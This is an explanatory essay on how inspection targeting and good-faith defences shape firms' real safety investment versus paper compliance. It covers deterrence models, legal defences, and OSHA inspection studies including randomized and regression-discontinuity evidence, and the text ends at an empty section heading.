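# How inspection targeting and good-faith defences shape firms' real safety investment

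## How inspections and legal defences enter a firm's decision to spend on safety

Government inspectors check whether workplaces, food businesses and polluting industries follow safety rules, and a firm that breaks a rule may have to pay a fine. Most regulators have too few inspectors to visit every firm regularly, so they must choose which firms to visit, when, and what to look at. This choice is called inspection targeting. Many laws also reduce or remove a firm's liability if it can show a sincere or documented effort to comply. Such rules are collectively called good-faith defences.

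Inspection targeting and good-faith defences can both increase real safety investment, meaning money, time or output that a firm gives up to reduce the chance or severity of harm, such as by fitting a guard to a machine, slowing a production line or keeping a filter clean. They can also produce paper compliance, where a firm holds policies and certificates that formally meet a requirement but leave the hazard unchanged. Outsiders may be unable to tell real investment from paper compliance for years, because even a badly run firm goes through most years without a serious accident.

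### Detection, penalty and the cost of precaution

Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, measured the expected penalty for an offence as the probability of punishment times its size, so a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine counts as $100. A firm compares this with what it saves by breaking the rule, which in safety regulation is mostly the cost of the precaution it didn't buy. In *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (2005) have the firm break the rule when its gain, g, is greater than p × f, where p is the chance of detection and f is the fine. If the violation does harm h, a fine of h ÷ p makes the firm take all of that harm into account, which means a fine of ten times the harm when regulators catch one violation in ten.

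Enormous fines can't fully make up for having only a handful of inspectors, as this argument taken literally suggests they could, because a firm can't pay more than it owns. Stigler added that if small and large violations carry the same ruinous penalty, someone who has already committed a small one has no reason to avoid a large one. Inspectors and courts also make mistakes, and huge fines make those mistakes more harmful. Most actual fines are far below these limits, though. Polinsky and Shavell describe fines for corporate health and safety violations as often minuscule compared with the firms' assets, and they cite an estimate that monetary sanctions on corporate offenders averaged 33% of the harm done, leaving aside civil penalties and private lawsuits.

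Because firms can pay only so much, regulators also have a reason to inspect them instead of waiting to fine those that have accidents. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a substandard chemical tank with a 10% chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of damage. A $10 million fine after a rupture and a $1 million fine for using the tank would give the owner the same incentive if the owner could pay either one. But an owner with $2 million can pay only the smaller fine in full, and regulators have to inspect the tank to impose it.

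Regulators have too few inspectors to visit workplaces often. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts have 1,651 inspectors for 12 million workplaces, or about one for every 7,300, according to a 2026 count by the trade union federation AFL-CIO, reported in EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High*. At that staffing level, federal OSHA would need 191 years to visit each workplace once, up from 84 years in 1991.

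Suppose OSHA inspected workplaces at random. Each would have roughly a 1-in-191 chance of a visit each year, so even a fine of 1,000,000 for lacking some precaution would mean an expected fine of only about 5,200 a year. No firm would spend 60,000 a year on the precaution to avoid that. Now suppose OSHA sends all its inspectors to the most dangerous twentieth of workplaces. Their yearly chance of a visit rises to about 10% and the expected fine to about 105,000, which is more than the precaution costs. The other workplaces can ignore inspectors if they know they won't be inspected.

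Specific deterrence is the effect of enforcement on the firm that inspectors visit or punish, and general deterrence is the effect on other firms that learn of it. Sending inspectors to the most dangerous firms may improve safety a lot at those firms but little elsewhere once other firms have worked out the rule. A few regulators do not have to choose which firms to visit. The Mine Safety and Health Administration, for example, must by law inspect each underground mine at least four times a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Safety Agencies Show No Signs of Relaxing Enforcement for 2026*. Its inspectors still have to decide what to look at underground.

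A visit is only one part of p. The inspector also has to notice the hazard, find a rule that covers it, and impose a penalty that holds up if the firm contests it. Bloomberg Government reports that between April 2022 and December 2024 OSHA carried out about 7,000 heat-related inspections and issued 60 heat citations under the general duty clause, the catch-all rule it uses where no specific standard applies. That is fewer than one citation per hundred visits, although many of those workplaces may have had no violations to cite.

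The simple calculation leaves out insurance premiums, lawsuits, reputation, and managers who would protect their workers even without the threat of a fine. It also assumes that the firm knows p, when most managers can only guess at it, and treats each fine as a one-off, when many regulators fine repeat violators more. It is still the right place to start, because it shows that a good-faith defence changes the chance that a firm pays after the regulator has caught it.

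### Four ways for a documented effort to count

Good-faith defences differ in how much liability they remove and in who has to prove what.

A complete defence removes the whole penalty. Under section 21 of Britain's *Food Safety Act 1990*, a person charged with a food offence escapes conviction by proving that "he took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence" to avoid it. Canadian law has a similar due diligence defence for a large class of regulatory offences. Libman, a Canadian judge, explains that once the prosecution proves that the prohibited act took place, the defendant, whether a person or a company, can avoid liability by proving on a balance of probabilities (more likely than not) that it took all reasonable care. The defence also covers a defendant who reasonably believed in mistaken facts that, if true, would have made the act innocent. The Criminal Law Notebook,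 a Canadian legal reference, quotes a Supreme Court judgment that gives the accused both the opportunity and the burden of proving due diligence. The court applies an objective standard, so sincerity alone is not enough.

This kind of defence is called an affirmative defence, which means the accused must raise and prove it, even when nobody disputes the violation. Placing the burden on the firm is sensible because the firm knows what it did to prevent the accident, while a prosecutor trying to prove negligence from outside would often fail. But the burden also leads firms that expect to need evidence to start producing it long before any accident.

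A safe harbour protects any firm that meets conditions the law lists in advance. *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc's survey of American AI laws, describes bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont that would shield AI developers from product liability suits if they test and audit their systems in line with industry practice and file a data sheet with the state's attorney general. The firm ordinarily has to show only that it met the conditions, not that meeting them amounted to reasonable care. It therefore knows beforehand exactly what will protect it, but it keeps that protection even if the conditions miss the real hazard.

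Under a rebuttable presumption, if the firm proves a limited fact, typically that it followed a recognised standard, the court presumes that it complied with the law. The regulator or plaintiff can then win only by proving that the firm fell short despite following the standard. Fryc's example is a Washington State bill, HB 2157, which would give such a presumption to firms that deploy AI under a risk management framework conforming to a recognised standard. The presumption protects a firm more when the other side has difficulty getting contrary evidence from inside the firm, and it works much like a safe harbour when the other side can't get that evidence at all.

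Penalty mitigation is the mildest form of defence, because the finding of violation stands and only the fine is reduced. OSHA's *Field Operations Manual* allows a reduction of up to 25% for good faith, normally only to employers with a written safety and health management system. It lists minutes of safety meetings and records of training sessions among the evidence of an acceptable programme. The reduction is not available for wilful or repeated violations, or for those with a high probability of causing the most serious kind of injury. The inspector assesses the programme and recommends a reduction, so the employer has no burden of proof as it would in court, but in practice an employer without evidence of a programme gets no reduction.

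### Effort goes where the reward is

Each of these rules gives a firm reason to produce both safety and evidence of safety, and outsiders see the evidence far more easily. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model this kind of problem. A principal, such as an employer, wants an agent to carry out several tasks, and the agent decides how much effort to put into each. The principal can't observe effort directly, so it pays a wage that rises with noisy signals of effort, which are better for some tasks than for others. In the main version of the model, the agent's burden depends only on the total effort across all tasks, so the agent puts effort where it earns the most. If the principal raises the reward for one task, the agent takes effort away from the others.

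Holmstrom and Milgrom's leading illustration is the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the narrow skills on the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the opponents could be right because teachers respond strongly to money. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentive should be on every other task that competes with it for attention, and in some cases a flat wage beats any performance pay. They also mention a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. Scores rose without any learning, which makes this a clear case of paper compliance.

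When the regulator is the principal and the firm is the agent, the easily measured task is keeping the safety file. Polinsky and Shavell describe a version of this problem with a pollution scrubber, a device that cleans exhaust gas. An official can easily verify that a factory has installed a scrubber, but not that anyone maintains it. If liability depends on fault, and the official can judge fault only by whether the scrubber is there, the firm buys one but has too little reason to maintain it. Strict liability avoids this problem because the firm pays for the harm it causes regardless of fault.

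According to the theory, a regulator can get firms to do more of a task it can't observe well in two ways. It can find a better measure of that task and reward firms based on it, or it can reward the competing task less, which here means giving firms less credit for documents.

The argument so far assumes that paperwork and real precautions compete, but sometimes they don't. A manager who has to write down every hazard in a plant may discover some that nobody had noticed, and a training record can be the by-product of real training. Where paperwork makes real precautions cheaper or more likely, rewarding paperwork also increases safety. Whether the two compete in practice is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a slaughterhouse and a chemical plant.

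### A file of documents against real precautions

The quality of the defence can make a large difference to a firm's decision, as a simple example illustrates. Suppose a firm has a 10% chance of an accident without precautions, and an accident brings a fine of 1,000,000. Real precautions cost 60,000 and cut the chance to 2%. A file of documents costs 10,000 and leaves the hazards unchanged.

Without a defence, the firm expects to pay 100,000 (10% of the fine) if it does nothing. If it takes real precautions, it expects to pay 80,000 (60,000 for the precautions plus 2% of the fine), so it invests.

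Now suppose the firm can raise a defence, and the court accepts the file 80% of the time, regardless of the firm's actual safety measures. A firm that buys only the file pays 10,000 for it. It also faces a 10% chance of an accident and, if one happens, a 20% chance of losing in court, which adds an expected cost of 20,000. The total of 30,000 is far lower than for any other option, so the firm stops investing in safety.

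Suppose instead that the court examines the defence more closely. A defence based on documents alone succeeds 10% of the time, and one backed by real precautions succeeds 90% of the time. Documents alone now cost the firm 10,000 plus 90,000, or 100,000, which is no better than doing nothing. Documents with real precautions cost 70,000 plus 2,000, or 72,000, so the firm invests again.

| What the firm does | No defence | Court accepts any file 80% of the time | Court accepts a bare file 10% of the time, a backed one 90% |
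|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Real precautions, no file | 80,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| File only | 110,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| Real precautions and file | 90,000 | 74,000 | 72,000 |

If a careful firm can count on its total of 72,000, the bare file becomes cheaper once it succeeds more than 38% of the time. If the court can't tell the two firms apart and accepts every file at the same rate, that threshold falls to 30%. Courts that often disbelieve careful firms therefore also reduce what a firm gains by being careful.

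The general condition is short. Let a be the chance that a careless firm with a file escapes, and b the chance that a careful firm with a file has to pay. Between two firms that both keep files, real precautions are the cheaper course if

1,000,000 × (0.10 × (1 − a) − 0.02 × b) > 60,000.

The careless firm and the careful firm both buy the file, so its price does not affect the choice between them. The incentive to be careful comes from the difference in how the law treats the two firms. Polinsky and Shavell reach the same conclusion in a more general setting. In their basic model, a violation is detected with probability p and fined f, and the law can err through mistaken acquittal (with probability a) or mistaken conviction (with probability b). These errors shrink the expected fine that deters a violation from p × f to (1 − a − b) × p × f. Both weaken deterrence, because a firm that violates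 the law may escape the fine and a firm that obeys may have to pay it anyway.

A good defence can give a firm more reason to take precautions than having no defence. Without any defence, precautions save the firm 80,000 in expected fines. With the discerning court, they save 88,000 compared with a bare file, and the careful firm's total cost is also lower. This is the best argument for good-faith defences, but it holds only while a and b are both small.

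The same arithmetic applies to OSHA's discount. If every firm with a file got 25% off the fine, a careless firm with a file would face a total of 85,000, against 80,000 for real precautions without a file. The firm would still invest, but only because doing so saves it 5,000, and a discount above 30% would make the file alone cheaper. Penalty mitigation does less harm than a complete defence mainly because it takes less off the fine.

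Careless firms are also overrepresented among the defendants a court sees after an accident. If half of all firms take real precautions and half don't, five in six accidents happen at the careless firms, because their accident rate is five times that of the careful ones. A court that accepted 80% of the files from each group would let off five careless firms for each careful one. The accident is itself some evidence that the firm was careless, and a judge who looks only at the file ignores it.

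In American cases on punitive damages, Fryc notes, compliance with industry standards usually helps a manufacturer show good faith, but courts have made exceptions where one manufacturer resisted safer designs because of their cost and where another knew of a remaining risk but neither warned of it nor fixed it. In both cases, evidence of what the firm knew and how it responded distinguished it from a careful one. Internal audits produce this kind of evidence, which is why some firms fear carrying them out.

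The example is crude because it assumes one fine, one accident, a regulator that always finds out, and a firm that knows all the odds. If the regulator learned of only half the accidents, doing nothing would cost 50,000 and real precautions 70,000, so the firm would not invest even if the law offered no defence. Targeting and defences both affect this comparison of costs, and courts that judge defences carefully can't make up for accidents the regulator never learns about.

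Uncertainty about the court can also lead firms to exceed the legal standard. Polinsky and Shavell point out that when courts observe precautions imperfectly, firms often have reason to do so to lower the risk of being mistakenly found at fault. In their model, firms exceed the standard by taking real precautions. But if the court mostly sees paperwork, the cheapest way to lower that risk is presumably to produce more paperwork.

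### Telling safety from compliance in the data

To find out whether a policy has led firms to invest in safety or only in paperwork, researchers need a measure that paperwork alone can't improve. Outcome measures record harm or something physically close to it, such as workers' injury compensation claims, hospital admissions for food poisoning, or pollution measured at the chimney by someone independent of the plant. Compliance measures record whether a firm meets requirements, as shown by citations, audit results, or the existence of a written programme.

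Citations are a convenient measure because agencies already count them, but their number depends on how hard inspectors look as well as on how many violations exist. Mondaq's *Fewer OSHA Inspections Causing Alarm* quotes a letter reporting that OSHA carried out 20% fewer inspections in April to September 2025 than in the same months of 2024, and that inspectors found 42% fewer wilful violations. American employers' compliance is unlikely to have improved that much in a year. Stigler made the same criticism of the Federal Trade Commission's report that, in fiscal 1966, it had inspected 12,625 plants and settled 213 cases under its fur and textile labelling rules. Those figures measure the agency's activity, not how much false labelling it prevented.

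Self-reports have a different weakness, which is that the firm has an interest in the result. Georgetown University's Kalmanovitz Initiative, summarising the AFL-CIO's 2026 report, describes underreporting of workplace injuries as widespread and gives an estimated true toll of 5.0 to 7.5 million injuries and illnesses a year in American private industry. A firm's recorded injuries can fall because its machines got safer or because a supervisor discouraged people from reporting injuries. They can also rise after an inspection because the firm has started to record them honestly.

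Outcome measures are also imperfect. Injured workers don't always file claims, a firm can tamper with a monitor, and most cases of food poisoning never reach a doctor. Severe accidents are so rare that a study may need thousands of firms, or many years, to detect a real change. Regulators also deliberately visit the more dangerous firms, so simply comparing inspected with uninspected workplaces can make inspections look as if they cause injuries. The most convincing studies avoid this problem by using settings where chance decided which firms the inspectors visited.

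## Workplace inspections in the United States: who is visited and what follows

OSHA makes unprogrammed inspections in response to events such as a death, a serious injury, a worker's complaint or a referral from outside the firm. It plans programmed inspections at workplaces or in industries that it considers dangerous. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, OSHA carried out 16,311 unprogrammed and 13,962 programmed inspections. In fiscal 2015, 9,037 inspections followed complaints from employees and 912 followed fatal or catastrophic accidents, according to Li and Singleton's *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (2017).

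OSHA handles many complaints and accident reports without visiting the workplace. Its *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* lists 24,162 investigations by phone and fax in fiscal 2025. After reports of severe injuries that year, it carried out 3,444 inspections and 9,334 "rapid response" investigations, its alternative to an inspection.

A firm's chance of a visit therefore depends partly on its own workers. Gray and Mendeloff (2002), in *The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries*, point out that workers' ability to call in OSHA can deter violations even where routine visits are rare. This deterrent is presumably weaker where workers are afraid to complain.

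### Lists built from injury rates

Before 1999, OSHA aimed its programmed inspections at industries with high injury rates. Inspectors often visited workplaces that were fairly safe, because safety varies a lot within an industry. In 1996 OSHA began a yearly survey of injuries at individual workplaces, the OSHA Data Initiative, and in 1999 it started using the results to choose inspection sites under a new programme called Site-Specific Targeting.

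*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) covers the programme from 2001 to 2010. According to its online appendix, each survey covered 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces with at least 40 employees in hazardous industries. OSHA calculated each workplace's DART rate, the yearly number of injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers that led to days away from work, restricted duties or a job transfer. The roughly 3,500 workplaces with the highest rates went on a primary list and the next 7,000 on a secondary list. In 2008, a workplace qualified for the primary list with a DART rate of at least 11, or a rate of at least 9 for injuries causing days away from work. Workplaces on the primary lists had an average DART rate of 12.8, compared with 2.3 for all private workplaces.

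Each of OSHA's 81 area offices then estimated how many of its listed workplaces it could inspect, and OSHA's software randomly selected that many. An office moved on to its secondary list only after it had inspected, or tried to inspect, every workplace selected on its primary list. Random selection prevents favouritism, but it also makes no use of what local inspectors know about particular plants.

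A firm learned it was on the list only when an inspector arrived unannounced. The inspector explained that the workplace had a high injury rate, walked through it looking for hazards, and then discussed any violations with managers. OSHA sent citations a few weeks later, usually with a fine, which it often reduced if the firm fixed the problem immediately. After a comprehensive inspection, a workplace was exempt from the programme for two years, or three from 2009 onwards.

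### Randomly chosen firms in California

California has its own agency, Cal/OSHA, which randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection between 1996 and 2006. Levine, Toffel and Johnson studied those inspections, and Levine (2012) presented their findings to a congressional committee in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*. They compared 409 randomly inspected firms with 409 uninspected ones, pairing firms from the same industry and region that were as close as possible in number of employees. All the firms had a single site and at least 10 employees.

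Inspections reduced the number of injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The decline lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. Costs may have fallen more than the number of injuries because inspections prevented serious injuries in particular, although a few expensive claims can also greatly change the total cost.

The researchers found no sign that inspections harmed the firms. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had disappeared, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. The estimated effect of inspections on employment was a 2.7% increase (95% confidence interval −0.5% to 5.8%), so a job loss of more than about half a percent is unlikely. The evidence on sales is much weaker, because the interval of −8.4% to 8.8% includes both substantial losses and substantial gains.

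For the average firm in the study, workers' compensation cost about $25,000 a year, so a 26% reduction is worth about $6,600 a year, or $33,000 over five years. Levine's larger estimate of $98,000 to $197,000 also includes indirect costs such as lost production. It relies on an insurer's survey in which executives put those costs at $2 to $5 for every dollar of direct cost. The study has no figures for what the firms spent on precautions, so its evidence of real safety investment is the fall in injuries.

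Levine compared the study to a clinical trial, but CLEAR, a US Department of Labor project that grades research, rated its causal evidence as moderate. The researchers didn't know the full pool from which Cal/OSHA had drawn its firms, so they used similar firms as controls, which had not necessarily been in the lottery. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms to visit. But CLEAR accepted that injury levels and trends had been similar at the inspected and uninspected firms before the inspections, which makes a large hidden difference between them less likely.

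The study measures only the effects of an inspection on the inspected firm, including specific deterrence. If the threat of inspection also made uninspected firms safer, comparing the two groups would miss that benefit.

### Workplaces just above and below the cutoff

Li and Singleton used the cutoffs in Site-Specific Targeting, rather than a lottery, to study inspections. Under the plan based on injuries in 2002, the primary cutoff was a DART rate of 15. A workplace with a rate of 15.1 is probably about as dangerous as one with a rate of 14.9, but that small difference could determine whether it went on the list.

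Being just above the cutoff increased a workplace's chance of an inspection under the programme by 22.7 percentage points and its chance of a penalty by 15.4 points. Because it didn't guarantee a visit, Li and Singleton scaled up the difference in later injury rates:

effect of an inspection = (injury rate just above the cutoff − injury rate just below) ÷ (inspection rate just above − inspection rate just below)

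By this method, called a fuzzy regression discontinuity, an inspection reduced the DART rate by 1.79 cases per 100 workers, or 20%. That reduction corresponds to a gap at the cutoff of only about 0.4 cases per 100 workers. OSHA also sent warning letters to every workplace with a rate above 7, but workplaces on both sides of the primary cutoff received them, so the letters can't explain the gap.

The reduction appeared only in the first calendar year after the round of inspections, and mainly in manufacturing. It was about twice as large as the reduction in California but did not last nearly as long. One likely reason for the larger size is that the estimate applies only to workplaces near the cutoff, whose injury rates were several times the national average. Inspectors may find more to fix there than at firms that Cal/OSHA drew at random from dangerous industries.

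The choice of measure may also matter. The California researchers counted compensation claims, while Li and Singleton used injuries that employers reported to OSHA. An employer can lower its DART rate without preventing any injuries, for example by leaving an injured worker on normal duties. Li and Singleton found no effect on the total rate of recorded cases. Such relabelling would produce that result, but a real effect on the total may also have been too small to detect. Their result also depends on the years included. When they used only the 2007 data, the effect was small and statistically insignificant, as it had been in an earlier report by Summit Consulting. The 20% figure is therefore less reliable than the California result.

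### A lottery across 29 states

Johnson and colleagues had a list of the workplaces that were included in the random selection but not chosen, which the California study lacked. They started with the target lists for 2001 to 2010 in the 29 states where federal OSHA inspects private employers. They kept only the lists from which an area office had chosen between 5% and 95% of workplaces, since an office that inspected nearly all or nearly none of its list had done little random selection.

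The researchers also removed workplaces that had closed, were exempt because of a recent inspection, or were listed because OSHA doubted their injury figures. This left 6,977 cases in which the software had assigned a workplace to inspection and 9,164 in which it hadn't. They then tracked serious injuries, meaning those that caused days away from work, for the year of the list and the next four years.

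Offices did not follow the lottery perfectly. By the end of the year after the list year, 73% of the assigned workplaces and 6% of the unassigned ones had received an inspection under the programme. Three years later the figures were 78% and 28%. Comparing workplaces by lottery assignment is more reliable than comparing visited with unvisited ones, because offices may have had reasons to skip some workplaces. However, it understates the full effect of a visit because some unassigned workplaces were later inspected too.

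Johnson and colleagues found that each inspection led to an average of 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. Without an inspection, the average workplace on these lists would have had about 27 serious injuries in that time. About 15% of the cases had no injury data after the lottery, but assigned and unassigned workplaces were equally likely to be missing, so the missing data probably didn't distort the result.

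This is the strongest evidence that OSHA inspections reduce harm. The effect is almost the same size as in California, even though the researchers used different injury data and covered many more states. They also had a control group from the same draw, which deals with CLEAR's main objection to the earlier study.

### Choosing workplaces by prediction

Johnson and colleagues also estimated how many injuries OSHA could have prevented by making the same number of inspections at other workplaces. They tested two rules, one sending inspectors to the workplaces predicted to have the most serious injuries and the other to those where an inspection was predicted to prevent the most.

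The researchers used Super Learner, which combines several prediction algorithms, for the first rule. For the second, they used a causal forest, which repeatedly splits workplaces into groups with similar characteristics and compares injuries at assigned and unassigned workplaces within each group. OSHA had sent inspectors by lottery to only some of the workplaces that each rule would have chosen, so the researchers could estimate the results of rules that OSHA had never used.

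OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries as it did by inspecting the workplaces where inspections were predicted to reduce injuries most. Inspecting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries could have prevented nearly as many. Johnson and colleagues value the improvement at up to $850 million over the decade. In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, published in The Regulatory Review, the same three researchers estimate that up to 16,000 fewer workers would have been injured.

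The rule aimed directly at preventing injuries did little or no better, probably because the plants with the most injuries to prevent are usually the best places to visit unless plants differ greatly in how they respond. Suppose one plant expects 50 serious injuries and an inspection would prevent 10% of them, while another expects 10 and an inspection would prevent 30%. The inspection would prevent five injuries at the first and three at the second, even though the second responds much more strongly.

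Injuries are also easier to predict than the effect of an inspection. An agency can check a forecast of injuries against later injuries, but it can never observe how many injuries an inspected plant would have had without the visit. Errors in the predicted effects can therefore cancel out much of the advantage of choosing workplaces by how many injuries an inspection would prevent. In a test on the lists for 2007 to 2010, Johnson and colleagues estimated that inspections would prevent 0.8 to 1.0 serious injuries a year at workplaces chosen by predicted injuries, and 0.6 to 0.7 at those chosen by predicted effect. The margins of error are too wide to say which rule is better.

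Both rules improve on OSHA's lists partly because a past injury rate is a poor guide to present danger. The 2008 lists used injuries from 2006, and a plant with a very bad year has often just been unlucky, so its rate would fall even without an inspection. OSHA also ranked workplaces by injuries per 100 workers. A plant with 40 workers and a rate of 15 has six injuries a year, while one with 1,000 workers and a rate of 5 has 50, so a rule based on the number of injuries would rank the larger plant higher. Inspecting the larger plant probably takes longer, though, so the gain may be smaller when measured per hour of inspectors' time than per visit.

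These estimates assume that firms wouldn't change their behaviour if OSHA changed its rule. But firms that learned which factors the algorithm used might alter their reports, and firms it never selected might take less care. A complicated algorithm is harder to manipulate than a published cutoff, but firms would also find it harder to know why they were selected. Johnson, Levine and Toffel acknowledge this concern about fairness and transparency.

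### Inspections with and without fines

Older studies suggested that inspections reduced injuries mainly when they ended in a fine. Gray and Mendeloff examined manufacturing plants in three periods, relating each plant's yearly change in injuries to inspections in that year and the three years before. Injuries fell more after inspections with penalties than after inspections in general, but the effect shrank from one period to the next.

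| Period | Fall in injuries after an inspection with a penalty | Fall after allowing for OSHA's choice of plants with worsening records |
|---|---|---|
| 1979–85 | 15% | 22% |
| 1987–91 | 8% | 15% |
| 1992–98 | 1%, statistically insignificant | about 7%, a preliminary estimate |

The last column corrects for the possibility that OSHA tended to inspect plants where injuries were already rising. Its estimate for the 1990s comes from only 860 plants, nearly all large. Gray and Mendeloff checked whether the decline came from changes in plant size, industry or inspection type. They found the decline in nearly every group and could not explain it.

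The evidence doesn't establish that the fine itself made the difference. Inspectors fine plants where they find violations, so the fined plants have something to fix. Also, in many of the visits without a fine in the early 1980s, the inspector looked only at the plant's injury records and left without inspecting the plant itself.

The 1% effect for the 1990s is hard to reconcile with the 9% in the lottery studies, which cover some of the same years. Plant size may explain part of the difference. Gray and Mendeloff found smaller effects at the largest plants, and large plants are overrepresented in their data, whereas the California firms had an average of 34 employees. Gray and Mendeloff also relied on employers' own injury records, which can become more complete after an inspection and so hide a real improvement.

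The effect does not seem to have disappeared for good. Levine lists Haviland and colleagues' study of manufacturing from 1998 to 2005 among those that link at least some OSHA inspections to fewer injuries. *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement* (Watson, 2025) cites earlier work by Haviland's team in which higher fines were associated with larger improvements in safety.

Watson compared inspected plants that were fined with similar inspected plants that weren't. After fines of less than $100 per worker, employment rose by about 5% and the chance of closure fell by half. After larger fines, employment fell by about 1% and the chance of closure rose by 70%. An average across all plants, like the one in California, can hide both effects.

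Watson argues that small fines often concern hazards that managers had overlooked and that are cheap to fix. Protecting construction workers from lead may only require washing their work clothes, and the average fine for lead violations is $12 per worker. Controlling exposure to methylene chloride, a solvent, requires expensive air filtration and monitoring, and the average fine is $6,500 per worker.

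A simple model from the same paper gives an idea of how little a typical fine can achieve by itself. Suppose that fixing a hazard costs C and saves the plant b in compensation payments and lost work. An inspector comes with probability π, imposes a fine F and makes the plant fix the hazard anyway. By waiting, the plant risks the fine but avoids the net cost, C − b, if no inspector comes. It fixes the hazard in advance if

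C − b ≤ F × π ÷ (1 − π).

The average fine is about $5,000. If an inspector comes once in 191 years, the federal average given earlier, that fine justifies spending a net $26 on prevention. With a 10% chance of a visit each year, the amount rises to about $560. OSHA's good-faith discounts reduce these amounts.

Fear of the next fine therefore probably explains only a small part of the fall in injuries after an inspection. Once inspected, a workplace on OSHA's lists was exempt from another routine visit for two or three years, so a manager who thought only about the odds of a visit would have had less reason to be careful. Levine suggests that firms become safer because they fix the violations, learn from the inspector or pay more attention to safety. All of these require an inspector to look at the hazards.

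### The records check of 1981

In late 1981, OSHA inspectors began reading a plant's injury log before deciding whether to inspect the plant. If the injury rate was below the average for manufacturing, the inspector left without looking at the machinery. OSHA intended the policy to save inspectors' time for more dangerous plants, but it also gave firms a strong reason to keep the injury rate in their logs low.

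A plant with 200 full-time workers and 11 recorded injuries in a year has a rate of 5.5 per 100 workers. If the average is 5, the plant faces a full inspection. By leaving two injuries out of the log, it can lower its rate to 4.5 and avoid the full inspection, at less cost than any real precaution that would have the same effect.

Ruser and Smith (1988), in *The Effect of OSHA Records-Check Inspections on Reported Occupational Injuries*, examined whether plants had responded in this way. Because some states and industries didn't use the records check, Ruser and Smith could compare how reported injuries changed after 1981 at plants that might face it and plants that wouldn't. Among 3,059 uninspected plants, they estimated that the policy lowered reported injury rates by 5% to 14%, depending on the statistical model.

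No inspector had visited these plants, so the decline can't have come from fixing hazards that inspectors found. Managers could have lowered their rates by preventing injuries or by recording fewer of them, and we can't tell which from reported injuries alone. A policy that rewards low injury rates gives firms some reason to become safer. But if nobody checks the records, leaving out an injury is easier than preventing one, which usually takes money or time.

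Events later in the decade make under-reporting more plausible. OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, and the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants then more than doubled, according to research that Levine cites. The fines are unlikely to have made factories twice as dangerous. Many injuries had probably been missing from the logs before then, in which case the records check had rewarded paper compliance.

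Even if the log was accurate, a low injury rate would have been a poor reason for an inspector to leave. The rate mostly reflects everyday injuries such as cuts and strains, which may have little to do with the chance of an explosion or a chemical leak.

### Guarding against missing injuries

An inspection can lead a firm to record more injuries or fewer, so the firm's own figures may understate or overstate the inspection's effect. The California researchers largely avoided this problem by using workers' compensation claims, because OSHA inspections don't change a firm's incentives to record them. Some injured workers never file a claim, but this distorts the result only if inspections change the share of injured workers who file.

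Johnson and colleagues had to use reports to OSHA, so they focused on injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, which employers are less likely to leave out. They also cite a comparison with compensation records from 2003 that found no systematic under-reporting to the survey. OSHA audited a random sample of the workplaces in the survey, with large fines for inaccurate answers, and found low rates of misreporting. These checks would still miss an injury the worker never reported to the employer.

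Li and Singleton give several reasons to doubt that under-reporting explains their result. Employers reported their injuries before OSHA set the cutoffs, so they couldn't aim just below one, and there is no unusual cluster of workplaces there. But the lack of a cluster is weak evidence of honest reporting, because employers who didn't know the cutoff could have under-reported without creating a cluster. Li and Singleton also looked at workplaces that OSHA inspected again within a year. Inspectors cited 0.32% of those above the cutoff and 0.35% of those below it for record-keeping violations, so there is no sign that workplaces above the cutoff had begun to keep worse records.

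Like researchers, regulators who rely on reported injuries can be misled by inaccurate records. *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013), an essay in The Regulatory Review by a University of Pennsylvania researcher, argued that targeting by injury rate sent inspectors to many firms that complied fully and missed dangerous firms whose rates were low only because their records were wrong.

OSHA's current plan tries to deal with this by inspecting some workplaces that look safe or that sent in no figures. OSHA's *Site-Specific Targeting (SST)* (2025) sets out four inspection lists:

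- workplaces with high DART rates in 2023;
- workplaces whose rates were at least twice the national average in 2022 and rose every year from 2021 to 2023;
- a random sample of workplaces with low rates in 2023, to check that their figures are accurate;
- a random sample of workplaces that failed to send in the required figures for 2023, to discourage employers from withholding them to avoid inspection.

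OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting plan requires inspectors to review three years of injury records at each workplace and also to carry out a comprehensive inspection, so they no longer leave when the records are good. The law firm Fisher Phillips notes in *OSHA's Updated Site-Specific Targeting Inspection Plan Just Took Effect* that OSHA deleted its earlier guidance on "record-only" inspections.

Because of the random samples, a firm can't be sure of avoiding inspection by reporting few injuries or none. How much this deters firms depends on how many of them OSHA visits. Between April 2023 and December 2024, OSHA carried out 652 inspections from all of the programme's lists, fewer than 400 a year. From 2001 to 2010, area offices in the 29 federal states had assigned an average of about 2,800 workplaces a year for inspection under the programme.

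On average, 59% of workplaces that had to file yearly injury reports between 2016 and 2020 didn't, according to an audit described in Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026). OSHA also couldn't tell whether a particular workplace had to report, which made it difficult to remind or cite the ones that hadn't. Under the current plan, inspectors who visit a workplace that filed no report must end the inspection if they learn that it didn't have to file one.

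### Targeting and inspection numbers in 2026

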